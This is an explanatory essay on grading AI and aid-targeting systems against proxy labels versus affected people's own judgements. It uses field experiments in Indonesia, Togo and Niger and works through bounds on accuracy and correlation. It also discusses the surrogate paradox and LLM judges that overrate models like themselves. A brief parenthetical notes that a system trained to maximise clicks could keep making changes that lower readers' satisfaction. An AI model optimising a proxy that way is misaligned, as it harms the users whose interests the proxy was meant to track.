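# Proxy Targets and Affected People's Judgements as Ground Truth for Evaluating AI Systems

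## What does it mean to grade an AI system against a proxy or against people's judgements?

Evaluators grade an AI system by comparing its outputs with a set of reference labels, called the ground truth. When the system helps make decisions about people (who gets aid, a loan or extra medical care), the labels usually come from records, such as what a patient's care cost or whether a borrower defaulted. Evaluators can also use the judgements of the people affected. The same system can score well against one and badly against the other, so readers need to know which one a score is based on.

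A family in an Indonesian village might still live in the large house it built in better years, even though its main earner is now too ill to work. The government has a small cash payment to hand out and wants to know whether this family is poor. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) uses almost the same example to explain how aid formulas go wrong, and its field experiment in 640 villages drew on three ways of deciding whether a family is poor.

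One answer is predicted consumption, which a proxy means test calculates with a formula based on a household's assets and other visible traits. The Indonesian version used 49 indicators, including the type of wall and roof, whether the family owned a television or a motorbike, and the education of the household head. Statisticians fitted the weights separately for each district using older survey data, and the formulas accounted on average for 48% of the variation in consumption. They predict higher consumption for a household with a large house and adjust little for a recent illness.

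Another is measured consumption. Interviewers ask the family what it consumes, divide the total by the number of people, and compare the result with a poverty line of about two dollars a day, adjusted for local prices. This comes closer to how the family lives now, though consumption surveys also have errors.

The interviewers can instead ask the family. In the experiment, they described a ladder with six steps, with the poorest people at the bottom and the richest at the top, and asked, "On which step are you today?" To turn the answer into a label, an evaluator still has to choose a cutoff, such as counting the bottom two steps as poor.

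Suppose, with invented figures, that the poverty line is 320,000 rupiah per person a month and the formula predicts that this family consumes 450,000. Interviewers find that it consumes 340,000, which is above the line only because the family is borrowing to buy food. The family puts itself on the bottom step. Refusing them aid is then correct according to the prediction and the measured consumption, but wrong according to the family's own judgement. If the family had been unable to borrow and its consumption had dropped to 300,000, the refusal would be correct only according to the prediction.

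### An accuracy figure needs a named reference

The government here cares about poverty. Poverty is a construct, which means an evaluator cares about it but cannot record it directly. A proxy target is a recorded quantity used as the label in place of the construct. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists several such pairs from real decision tools, in which the cost of care stands in for medical need, loan default for creditworthiness, re-arrest for recidivism, and a supervisor's review for job performance. The proxy means test is a proxy for measured consumption, which is itself a proxy for poverty.

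Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the reference. For $n$ cases with outputs $\hat{y}_i$ and reference labels $r_i$,

$$\text{accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = r_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Swap one set of labels for another and the number can change while every output stays the same. Accuracy against the proxy uses the proxy target as $r$. Accuracy against judgements uses what affected people judge to be right.

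The ground truth can change within a single paper. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo used a machine-learning model to choose recipients of emergency cash from their mobile-phone records. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, evaluated this approach in two settings. In the country's 100 poorest cantons, its smallest administrative units, the approach was 69% accurate when judged against a proxy means test. In a simulated nationwide programme, it was 71% accurate when judged against measured consumption. The two figures measure agreement with different ground truths among different people, so the small gap between them means very little.

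More telling is how a proxy means test did when the researchers graded it against consumption in the national data. It was right 78% of the time about who belonged to the poorest 29%. A phone model that reproduced the formula's list exactly would therefore score 100% against the formula and 78% against consumption. Even 78% needs some context, because picking people at random scored 59%. (Most people are not in the poorest 29%, and a random list of that length leaves most of them off.)

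Relabelling can also raise a score. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a classifier that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. The investigators regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, trained a new classifier and got 92%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need the distinctions that the regrouping removed. The term "ground truth" came into use in remote sensing in the 1960s for measurements made on the ground rather than from a distance, and it still suggests that labels are more certain than many of them are. Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth results from human choices about what to observe, which categories to use and who does the labelling. This is compatible with thinking that some choices are much better than others.

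The choice of reference also determines who is counted as wrong when a person and a system disagree. Risk tools in criminal courts often rate young defendants as high-risk because younger people are re-arrested more often. Judges sometimes override these ratings because they consider young defendants less culpable. An evaluator who uses re-arrest as the ground truth will count many of those overrides as failures to rely on a correct tool. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) point out in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that this conclusion is valid only to the extent that re-arrest matches what the judge was trying to achieve. The judge uses the tool, but the defendant is the one jailed or released, and might apply yet another standard.

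### What an affected person can judge

A judgement here is what an affected person says about their own condition ("We are on the bottom step"), the outcome ("We should have got the money"), or the procedure ("Counting roof tiles is no way to choose").

People can hold these judgements in any combination. A woman whom the programme turned down may agree that the neighbours it selected are poorer than she is, and still resent that an official recorded her motorbike but never asked about her hospital bills. Her brother may think the formula is a fair way to choose and still be sure that it got his own case wrong. A report of "agreement with affected people" that doesn't specify what the agreement is about is incomplete in the same way as a report of accuracy that doesn't specify what it was measured against.

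Judgements of condition and of outcome are about single cases, so an evaluator can compare them with a system's outputs and compute its accuracy. A judgement of the procedure is about the system as a whole, so it provides no labels for individual cases and can enter an evaluation only as a rating.

Satisfaction is a separate measure of how affected people rate an outcome or a procedure once they have experienced it. In the Indonesian experiment, after officials had posted the list of recipients and paid out the money, villagers could fill in an anonymous complaint card with three yes-or-no questions: whether they were satisfied with the list, whether it left out any poor households, and whether it included any that were not poor. The first question measures satisfaction, while the other two call for a judgement of whether the list is right. A villager who saw no errors in the list could still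 be unhappy with the programme.

The timing of the questions widens the gap. The interviewers asked the ladder question in November and December 2008, before anyone had told the households about the programme. They asked about satisfaction in February and March, after the payments. In a hypothetical case, a household places itself on the fourth step in November and says that aid should go to people worse off. The system then turns the household down. In February the family sees the name of a neighbour with a better house on the list pinned up at a food stall, and is furious. The refusal would count as a success when measured against the household's earlier judgement, even though a satisfaction survey would record it as a failure.

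Conversely, the same household may be delighted if it gets the money by mistake, even though the output contradicts what it said in November. Satisfaction tends to rise when a programme gives out more money, whereas agreement with an earlier judgement does not, so a programme with a bigger budget could please more people without choosing recipients any better.

### Who counts as affected

Affected people are those who bear the consequences of a system's output, whether or not they use the system. In Togo, officials used the model's scores, and the model ranked mobile subscribers. People without access to a mobile phone were in neither group. The programme paid through mobile money, so they could not receive anything, and the model had no records from which to score them. An evaluation that samples only phone subscribers cannot capture their views of the arrangement.

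Paid raters are different from all of these. Contractors who compare or grade a model's answers produce much of the labelling behind modern language models. Högberg and colleagues cite researchers who aligned a version of GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors and warned that these contractors clearly did not represent the full range of people who would use the models and be affected by them. A rater may well use such a model at home, but when rating, they are usually judging an answer to somebody else's question, and a wrong label harms that other person. Raters also disagree with one another, so somebody has to decide whose labels to keep.

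Democratic theorists have long argued over the related question of who should have a say in a decision. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, sorts the main answers into three: everyone the decision affects, everyone subject to it, or everyone who shares national, social or cultural ties. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, connects the first answer, known as the all-affected principle, with the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all.

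In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin worked out the main difficulty with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose officials can make one payment, to either of two households. The payment changes only the recipient's situation, so on a literal reading only the recipient is affected and entitled to a say. Nobody can know which household that is until the decision has been made, yet both plainly had a stake in it.

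Goodin's solution is to count everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda, since someone also chose which options to consider. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes his conclusion that, ideally, nearly every person alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Lagerspetz thinks this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but also that it defeats the principle's purpose, which was to draw a boundary around the voters.

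Goodin replies that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel out. Lagerspetz doubts this, since people with no real stake still vote from prejudice or from opinions about how others should live. In his example, there are a thousand affected people and a million unaffected ones. Even if the million voted at random, one side would typically lead by around a thousand votes, and they would overturn a unanimous vote of the thousand roughly one time in six. If they shared a slight prejudice against the thousand's choice, they would nearly always overturn it. An evaluator who pools a few affected people with a large panel of outsiders faces the same problem.

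An evaluation does not need a theory of who should have a vote, because it has to ask people for their judgements but need not give them power over the result. For an aid list with a fixed number of places, the sensible population to survey is every household that the programme could have paid, including those it turned down and those its technology could not reach. Surveying only recipients repeats the error of the literal reading. The principle concerns people's interests, and the usual way to learn what those are is to ask them. Goodin (2011) says in *Democratically Binding* that we typically treat people as the best judges of their own interests, with exceptions such as young heirs and the infirm elderly, for whom guardians speak.

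### Why evaluators use proxies anyway

Evaluators grade AI systems against proxies mostly because the records already exist. A bank has records of who defaulted and a hospital has records of what it billed, but neither has a record of creditworthiness or medical need. The records are incomplete, however. A bank sees defaults only among the people it lent to, so it has no label for the applicants it turned away.

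Speed also matters, especially in an emergency. When Togo launched its programme in April 2020, it had no register of poor households and no time to build one, and its latest census, from 2011, had no data on household wealth. The researchers could not feasibly collect consumption data in their phone survey later that year, so they used a proxy means test as the ground truth in the poorest cantons.

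Proxies are cheaper than measuring everyone's consumption but not necessarily cheaper than asking people, which weakens the cost argument for using them. *Targeting accuracy and impact of a community-identified waiver card scheme*, a study from Afghanistan, explains that proxy means tests rely on information that is easier to collect than consumption. In the Indonesian experiment, however, the formula cost $146 per village to administer because officials had to visit every home, while a meeting at which villagers ranked one another from richest to poorest cost $65. With the villagers' time included, the costs were $153 and $110.

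Resistance to manipulation is probably the best reason to use a proxy. The ladder question worked as a measure partly because families' answers didn't affect whether they got aid. If the interviewers had announced that families on the bottom two steps would get cash, every family would have had a motive to place itself there. A house is harder to hide from a government surveyor than an income is. Some proxies are much easier to manipulate than others, though. Aiken and colleagues also tested a simple rule that gave aid to the subscribers who spent least on calls and texts, and warned that people might game it if the government used it repeatedly. People expecting another round of payments would only have to make fewer calls.

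## How far apart can the two accuracy scores be?

An evaluator who knows a system's proxy score and how often the proxy disagrees with people's judgements can work out a range for how well or badly the system might do against those judgements. This range is often wide.

### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose a system sorts 100 households into poor and not poor. The proxy is measured consumption, and the system's output differs from it for 10 households. Interviewers also ask each household whether it is poor, and these judgements differ from the proxy for 20 households. A disagreement of that size is plausible. In Togo, the aid formula and measured consumption disagreed about 22% of people.

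With only two possible labels, two disagreements cancel out. If the system labels a family poor, its measured consumption puts it above the line, and the family calls itself poor, then the system and the family agree. The system contradicts a household only when exactly one of the two disagreements occurs. Let $e$ be the rate at which the system errs against the proxy, $d$ the rate at which the proxy disagrees with judgements, and $b$ the share of cases in which both happen. Then

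$$\text{error against judgements} = e + d - 2b.$$

The evaluator usually doesn't know the overlap $b$, but it can't exceed the smaller of $e$ and $d$. It also can't fall below zero or, if $e + d$ is greater than 1, below $e + d - 1$, because the two sets of cases then have to overlap. Putting these extremes into the formula gives

$$|e - d| \;\le\; \text{error against judgements} \;\le\; \min(e + d,\; 2 - e - d).$$

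In the example, the system's output differs from the proxy for 10 households, and 20 households disagree with the proxy. If all 10 are among those 20, the system contradicts only 10 households, so its accuracy against judgements is 90%. If none of them are, it contradicts 30 households and is 70% accurate. If the two kinds of error are independent, they coincide for 2 households, so the system contradicts 26 and is 74% accurate.

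Independence here means that the system matches the proxy equally often whether or not the household agrees with the proxy. This is a reasonable first guess for a system trained to predict the proxy, but it can be wrong in either direction. A system with access to hospital bills might differ from the proxy mainly by classing as poor families who are ill and borrowing to buy food. Those families also call themselves poor, so the system's accuracy against households' own judgements would be nearer 90%. A system that relies on phone records might make errors mainly for households that share a phone. For many of these, consumption and the household's own judgement agree, so the system would be wrong by both measures and its accuracy against households' judgements would be nearer 70%.

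Predicting the proxy better narrows the range of possible accuracy against judgements without necessarily raising that accuracy. If the system's error against the proxy drops from 10% to 5%, its accuracy against judgements must lie between 75% and 85%. If the error drops to zero, the accuracy is exactly 80%. A system that started at 90% against judgements would lose 10 points by becoming perfect against the proxy.

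Guerdan and colleagues recommend using the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and colleagues, to consider what concerns would remain if a model could predict the proxy perfectly. In the algebra, $d$ remains, and no improvement to the model's predictions of the proxy can reduce it.

When there are more than two labels, an output and a judgement can both differ from the proxy without matching each other. This changes the upper limit on error to $e + d$ or 100%, whichever is smaller. The lower limit is still $|e - d|$.

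Evaluators rarely know $d$ exactly. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) considers a similar case, in which a reference set contains an unknown number of mistakes. Its limits on accuracy remain valid as long as the evaluator does not underestimate that number. An upper limit on $d$ likewise gives valid limits here, but the range is wider. If the evaluator knows only that $d$ is at most 20%, the system with 10% error against the proxy could have any accuracy against judgements from 70% to 100%. The top of the range rises to 100% because $d$ might be 10%, with the system's errors against the proxy falling on the same households where the proxy and the judgements disagree.

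### A perfect system can rank second

The system above, system A, scores 90% against the proxy. A second system, B, matches what every household says about itself, so it differs from the proxy for the 20 households that disagree with the proxy and scores 80% against it. An evaluator who ranks the two systems by the proxy will choose A, although B is 100% accurate against the households' judgements and A is at most 90% accurate.

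The reversal can happen even when the proxy scores are far apart. Suppose one system scores 95% against the proxy and another scores 60%. If the first system matches the proxy for all 20 households whose judgements disagree with it, its accuracy against judgements is 75%. If the second system differs from the proxy for all 20, its accuracy is 80%. Switching from the proxy to judgements changes the labels of 20 households, so it can lower one system's score and raise the other's by at most 20 points each. Only a lead of more than 40 points, or $2d$ in general, guarantees that the order stays the same.

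Random mistakes in the labels would be much less harmful. If the proxy were the households' own answers, but with 20% of them flipped at random by a careless typist, a system that matched every real answer would score about 80% against the typed ones. Over a large number of households, no other system could do better, because none can predict which answers the typist flipped. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves more generally that the classifier with the highest true accuracy also scores highest on the faulty labels, provided that the errors depend only on the true label and the correct label remains the most likely one to be recorded.

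In the typist's case, a system can't score much above 80% against the proxy except by luck. System A scores 90%, so the proxy's disagreements with households can't be random, and system A has learned part of the pattern in those disagreements. When a system agrees with the proxy more often than the affected people do, part of its high score comes from copying proxy answers that those people dispute.

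### Scores on a scale

Many systems give each person a score, such as a predicted level of need, instead of a yes or no. Evaluators then often report a correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between the system's score and the proxy, and $r_2$ the correlation between the proxy and people's judgements. The correlation $r_3$ between the system's score and people's judgements must then lie in the range

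$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}.$$

*When is correlation transitive?* derives this range by splitting the system's score and people's judgements into two parts each. With everything rescaled to mean zero and variance one, the score is $r_1$ times the proxy plus a remainder, and the judgements are $r_2$ times the proxy plus another remainder. Both remainders are uncorrelated with the proxy. The parts that follow the proxy contribute $r_1 r_2$ to the correlation between score and judgements. The rest depends on how the two remainders are related, which the proxy provides no information about. The correlation is at the top of the range if the remainders are perfectly correlated and at the bottom if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

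With both correlations at 0.7, which many social scientists would call strong, the range is $0.49 \pm 0.51$, so the correlation between the system's score and people's judgements could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. John D. Cook's *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains this geometrically, treating a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees. Two such angles in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees, which has a slightly negative cosine.

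Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if

$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 > 1.$$

If both correlations are 0.7, their squares sum to 0.98, so the guarantee narrowly fails. Langford, Schwertman and Owens discussed this problem in *The American Statistician* in 2001. Freakonometrics' *Non transitivity of correlation for random vectors in dimension 3* (2012) traces the underlying inequality to an exercise Kendall set in 1948. The counterexample in the 2001 paper, as Good Morning America retold it, used batting records from the New York Yankees. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs. But players who hit more triples did not tend to hit more home runs, presumably because triples take speed and home runs take power.

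Guaranteeing a useful third correlation requires much stronger correlations than guaranteeing a positive one. For the third to be at least 0.5, two equal correlations would each have to be about 0.87. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out such thresholds for researchers who want to connect variables from different studies. Evaluators are often in that position, with one team reporting how well a model predicts a benchmark and another reporting how well the benchmark tracks users' ratings. The bound also assumes that all three quantities describe the same people, so even the wide range above may not hold if the two teams studied different populations.

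Without other information, the middle of the range is a sensible guess. *When is correlation transitive?* shows that if the three variables are "generic", meaning random directions in space, the expected third correlation is $r_1 r_2$. Two correlations of 0.7 give an expected 0.49, and two of 0.3 give 0.09. A commenter on the post objected that it is better to ask what causes the correlations, and its author agreed that the product is useful only when nothing else is known. Evaluators usually know more. For example, if a need score includes illness, and illness affects people's view of their own condition more than it affects the proxy, the two remainders are probably positively correlated, which would make the product too low.

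### When a change raises the proxy and lowers satisfaction

The comparisons so far have kept the systems fixed, but in practice people use proxy scores to choose changes, such as a new version of a model or a new way to target aid. A correlation across people between the proxy and what it stands for is a poor guide to what a change will do. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that systems with accurate predictions sometimes fail to improve outcomes for the people they make predictions about. They cite a study suggesting that an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin had weak or no effects on students' success. A change can also harm people while the proxy score improves.

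Take a news app that records clicks but cares about its readers' satisfaction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that

$$\text{satisfaction} = 0.5 \times \text{clicks} - \text{outrage},$$

and that clicks and outrage are independent across readers, each with a variance of 1. Readers who click more are on average more satisfied, and the correlation is about 0.45. The app's owners then introduce angrier headlines, which raise every reader's clicks by one unit and every reader's outrage by one unit. Satisfaction changes by $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Someone who had extrapolated from the old data would have predicted a gain of 0.5.

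Checking the correlation again after the change would not reveal the problem. Among readers of the new version, clicks and satisfaction still have a correlation of 0.45, because everyone has moved by the same amount. Even if the owners give each version to half the readers and pool the data, the correlation is still positive, at about 0.29. They would have to compare the average satisfaction of the two halves to notice the loss. The redesign lowers satisfaction whenever it raises outrage by more than half as much as clicks. (A system trained to maximise clicks would have a reason to keep making such changes, which is one way that overoptimisation can happen.)

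Medical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a measure used in place of the outcome of interest in a trial, usually because that outcome is rare or takes years to appear. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known case, a drug for irregular heartbeats (ventricular arrhythmias). Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

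Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, had already proposed a demanding standard for surrogates. He wanted a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate to be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. To make this checkable, he required the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the outcome. For a treatment $Z$, a surrogate $S$ and an outcome $Y$, a simplified version of his criterion is

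$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Once you know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment a patient received should not help you predict the outcome. Prentice stated this condition for rates of death or disease over time, and also required the surrogate to help predict the outcome. Tumour shrinkage, for example, fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the drugs has side effects that kill patients whose tumours have shrunk. Clicks in the news app fail as a surrogate for satisfaction in the same way. Among readers with the same number of clicks, those who got the angrier headlines are on average one unit less satisfied, because their outrage is on average one unit higher.

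Prentice's criterion applies to a surrogate and a particular set of treatments, so a proxy that passes for one set may fail for another. He suggested that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, clicks might be adequate for comparing two font sizes but useless for comparing two styles of headline. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates this good. He cited a large prevention trial in which the treated and control groups differed substantially in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not show the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the criteria are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary.

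VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, examined how the paradox can arise even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly and positively correlated. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists his three questions for judging this danger. One is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a route other than the surrogate, as outrage does in the news app. Another is whether something else might explain the correlation. Readers with plenty of free time may both click more and be more content, which could hide that extra clicking makes people less content.

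His remaining question is whether the people whose surrogate changes with the treatment are different from the people whose outcome changes with the surrogate. For example, a redesign might lead readers who get nothing from clicking to click much more, and readers who value their clicks to click slightly less. Average clicks would then rise while average satisfaction fell. Answering "probably not" to all three questions is a reason for more confidence, though the answers rely on judgement rather than a statistical test.

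Prentice's standard is stricter than necessary if the only aim is to avoid the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. First, the chance of a reader of the app reaching any given level of satisfaction must not fall as clicks rise. Second, the redesign must shift the whole distribution of clicks upwards or leave it unchanged. Third, at any given number of clicks, that chance must be at least as high for readers of the new version as for readers of the old one. The third condition allows the redesign to have extra benefits that clicks don't capture, but no extra harms. Checking it requires satisfaction data from both versions, which the owners hoped to avoid collecting.

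They might collect it for one redesign and then rely on clicks for later ones. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) studies this situation, where an earlier trial recorded both the surrogate and the outcome but a later trial recorded only the surrogate. It tries to assess the risk that the treatment in the later trial did harm. Any answer depends on how far we assume the earlier relationship between surrogate and outcome still holds, and the later trial's data cannot confirm that assumption.

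Averages can also hide harm to some of the people affected. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes how Ma and colleagues studied an individual version of the paradox in 2021 and set limits on the share of people for whom a favourable surrogate could mask harm. For example, a redesign could raise average satisfaction while many readers click more but enjoy the app less.

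### Where real systems fall

An evaluator can't determine from the algebra where a real system falls within these bounds. That depends on the overlap between the two kinds of error, or on the correlation between the two remainders, and neither can be calculated from the proxy score. Some of the best evidence that the overlap matters comes from language models used as judges, whose verdicts stand in for correct answers or human preferences.

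These judges' errors are correlated with those of the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' true accuracy with the accuracy that a judge model gave them. Each judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company or family, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. It also underrated stronger models, as with system B, because it marked correct answers as wrong on questions that it got wrong itself.

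Even so, judge errors often leave the ranking of models largely unchanged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared judges' rankings with those based on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Uncorrected verdicts could change the order of the models, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge the order was already largely correct, and a correction estimated from a limited set of human labels added noise. In an audit of five image generators, *KnowVis* (2026) corrected the judge errors it had identified, and the top model stayed first while no model moved by more than one place. Five models are too few to show that such errors are harmless in general, and correcting them does not show how the people affected would rank the models.

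For the system that scored 90% against the proxy, the bounds on its accuracy against households' own judgements were 20 points apart. Asking 400 randomly chosen households for their judgements would normally give an estimate of that accuracy to within about 4 points either way.

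## What happened when both standards were applied to the same aid decisions?

Two randomised experiments, one in Indonesia and one in Niger, tested aid decisions against both measured consumption and the judgements of the people affected. In both countries, a formula was better than villagers at finding households with low consumption. Indonesians were happier when villagers chose the recipients, whereas people in Niger slightly preferred a formula.

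### Three ways to choose in Indonesia

The Indonesian government had practical reasons to care about both standards. Its national cash programme, which aimed to reach the poorest third of households, paid about 19 million. Alatas and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that 45% of the money went to households that weren't poor, while 47% of poor households got nothing. People protested against the lists of recipients, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

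The experiment randomly assigned 640 sub-villages, neighbourhoods of 54 households on average, to one of three methods of choosing aid recipients. Each recipient household got a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a labourer earns in a day. The government fixed the number of payments for each sub-village beforehand, at about 30% of households overall, so the methods could differ only in whom they picked.

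In 209 sub-villages, the proxy means test picked the households with the lowest predicted consumption.

In another 214, residents chose the recipients, an approach called community targeting. A facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the richest households and the other for the poorest. He then drew name cards in random order and asked the meeting whether each household was better or worse off than those already on the string. This took 1.7 hours on average. The villagers knew that the poorest households would get the money, but not how many.

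The remaining 217 used a hybrid. Villagers ranked everyone by the same method, but the facilitator told them at the start that the government would check the results. Enumerators then visited the lowest-ranked households, 1.5 times as many as there were payments, and the formula determined which of them received one.

### The best method depended on the reference

Interviewers had measured the consumption of about nine households per sub-village before the programme began. Judged by those measurements, the formula misclassified about 30% of households, either by leaving out a poor one or by paying one that wasn't poor. Community ranking and the hybrid each misclassified about 33%. The gap is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance. All three methods missed roughly half of the poor. Handing out the same number of payments at random would have misclassified about 44%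 of households.

Most of the extra errors in the community villages involved households near the poverty line. Community ranking paid about 30% of the poorer half of non-poor households, compared with 23% for the formula. It made slightly fewer errors than the formula among the very poorest households, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The average consumption of recipients was therefore about the same under every method. In a simulation with payments of 100,000 rupiah a month, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% under the formula and to 32.0% under community ranking.

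The researchers also compared each method's full ranking with four other rankings of the same households. One was based on consumption. The other three were based on judgements of how well off each household was, made by its neighbours in confidential interviews, by the head of the sub-village, and by the household itself, using the six-step ladder. The table shows the average rank correlations. The figures for community ranking and the hybrid are the formula's average correlation plus the estimated effect of switching from the formula to that method.

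| Reference ranking | Formula | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' confidential rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Sub-village head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Household's own ladder step | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Community ranking gained most against the rankings by neighbours and by the sub-village head, by about 0.25 in each case, but these results are also the least surprising. People who rank their neighbours in an interview and again at a meeting a few weeks later will probably give similar answers. The ladder is a better test because each household used it to describe itself. Community ranking also did better against the ladder, by about 0.10.

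Households' views of how poor they were correlated more strongly with their neighbours' rankings (0.45) than with their measured consumption (0.26). A government that wanted to know how poor households consider themselves would therefore learn more from neighbours' rankings than from measured consumption.

Even the formula's ranking matched self-assessments better than consumption did, with a correlation of 0.34, although statisticians had built the formula to predict consumption. Multiplying the formula's correlation with consumption by consumption's correlation with self-assessments, a reasonable estimate when nothing else is known, would have given only about 0.12. One possible reason for the closer match is that a consumption survey is a noisy measure and covers only a single period. Another is that people think of their house, their motorbike and their schooling when they decide which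 step they are on, and the formula counts all of these.

### Why villagers chose different households

The researchers tested for elite capture, the common worry that local leaders will use community targeting to steer money to themselves and their friends. They opened half of the meetings to everyone and limited the other half to at most seven people chosen by the sub-village head. About 48% of households attended the open meetings and 18% the restricted ones, but the error rates were almost identical. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money under community ranking than under the formula.

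Fatigue is a more plausible explanation for some of the errors. Ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons. Because the facilitators drew the cards in random order, the researchers could compare households that came up early with those that came up late. In the community villages, the last household was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first (5.9 in the 2010 working paper), but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11). Early in the meetings, villagers did slightly better than the formula even when judged by consumption. Later, more of the richer households ended up on the list.

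Villagers' confidential rankings suggest that they knew something about their neighbours' consumption that the formula did not capture. Among households that the formula ranked equally, those 10 percentiles higher in consumption were on average 1.3 percentiles higher in their neighbours' rankings. The researchers could not rule out that the enumerators also recorded things the neighbours didn't know.

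Alatas and colleagues conclude that neighbours' rankings differed from consumption mainly because neighbours had a different concept of poverty. Among households with the same consumption, neighbours ranked those headed by a widow about 10 percentiles poorer and those with a serious illness about 4 percentiles poorer. They ranked households connected to local leaders about 9 percentiles richer. These adjustments make sense if poverty includes having little capacity to earn and nobody to turn to in a bad year. Holding meetings during the day brought in more women but did not change the lists, which suggests that men and women broadly shared this view.

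If neighbours at a meeting give money to a widow who consumes slightly more than the poverty line, the choice is wrong when measured by consumption but right by the neighbours' own judgement. They may well have known roughly how much she consumed.

Widows may judge their own position differently from their neighbours. Households headed by widows placed themselves only about 1 percentile lower than others with the same consumption, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Perhaps the neighbours saw a risk that the widows had got used to, or perhaps they assumed widows must be struggling, but we can't tell which from the rankings.

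### Satisfaction came from more than the list

After the payments, interviewers in Central Java asked villagers how satisfied they were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.0 in formula villages and 3.3 in community villages. On average, people in community villages wanted to add 0.9 households to the list and remove 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 1.0 in formula villages. Complaint boxes held an average of 0.6 complaints in community villages and 1.7 in formula villages. In community villages, 94% of sub-village heads called the method appropriate, compared with 57% in formula villages.

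In their 2010 working paper, Alatas and colleagues concluded that villagers seemed to be happier because they knew the choice had come from a local process, rather than because the list was more accurate by their own standard. Satisfaction was no higher after open meetings than after restricted ones, so people did not seem to need to attend to be satisfied. The researchers also estimated how the formula would have ranked every household, and found that the gain in satisfaction did not depend on how closely a village's list matched that ranking. The 2012 journal version reports the same tests but adds that the list itself may also be important, since villagers wanted fewer changes to it.

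The caution is justified because the test compared lists with the formula's ranking, which villagers have no particular reason to care about. Two lists can be equally far from that ranking while one is much closer to what villagers believe. Checking whether satisfaction rose as the list got closer to neighbours' confidential rankings would have been more informative.

The hybrid offers some indirect evidence on this. Its lists were clearly closer to neighbours' rankings than the formula's lists were, yet households were not significantly more satisfied with them. They had sat through a meeting and then seen enumerators overrule it. (The sub-village heads did like the hybrid better than the formula, and complaints fell by about a third, so the evidence isn't all on one side.)

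If the process explanation is even partly right, satisfaction can't be used to measure accuracy. A programme that reproduced the villagers' list exactly but never held a meeting would be as accurate against their judgements as the meeting was, but people would probably be less satisfied with it. A government could also win more approval by holding meetings without correcting any mistakes.

Satisfaction still matters apart from accuracy, because officials who refuse to hand out money can stop a programme however accurate its list is. *Targeting in Ultra-Poor Settings* (Schnitzer, Della Guardia and Lake, 2022), a study of rural areas in six Sahel countries, warns that the way a programme selects recipients can strengthen or weaken social cohesion.

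### Niger: the formula was at least as popular

Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar experiment as part of Niger's national cash programme. The payments were much larger, at about $20 a month for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of 318 villages to community targeting, a proxy means test, or a second formula that predicted how often households ate different kinds of food.

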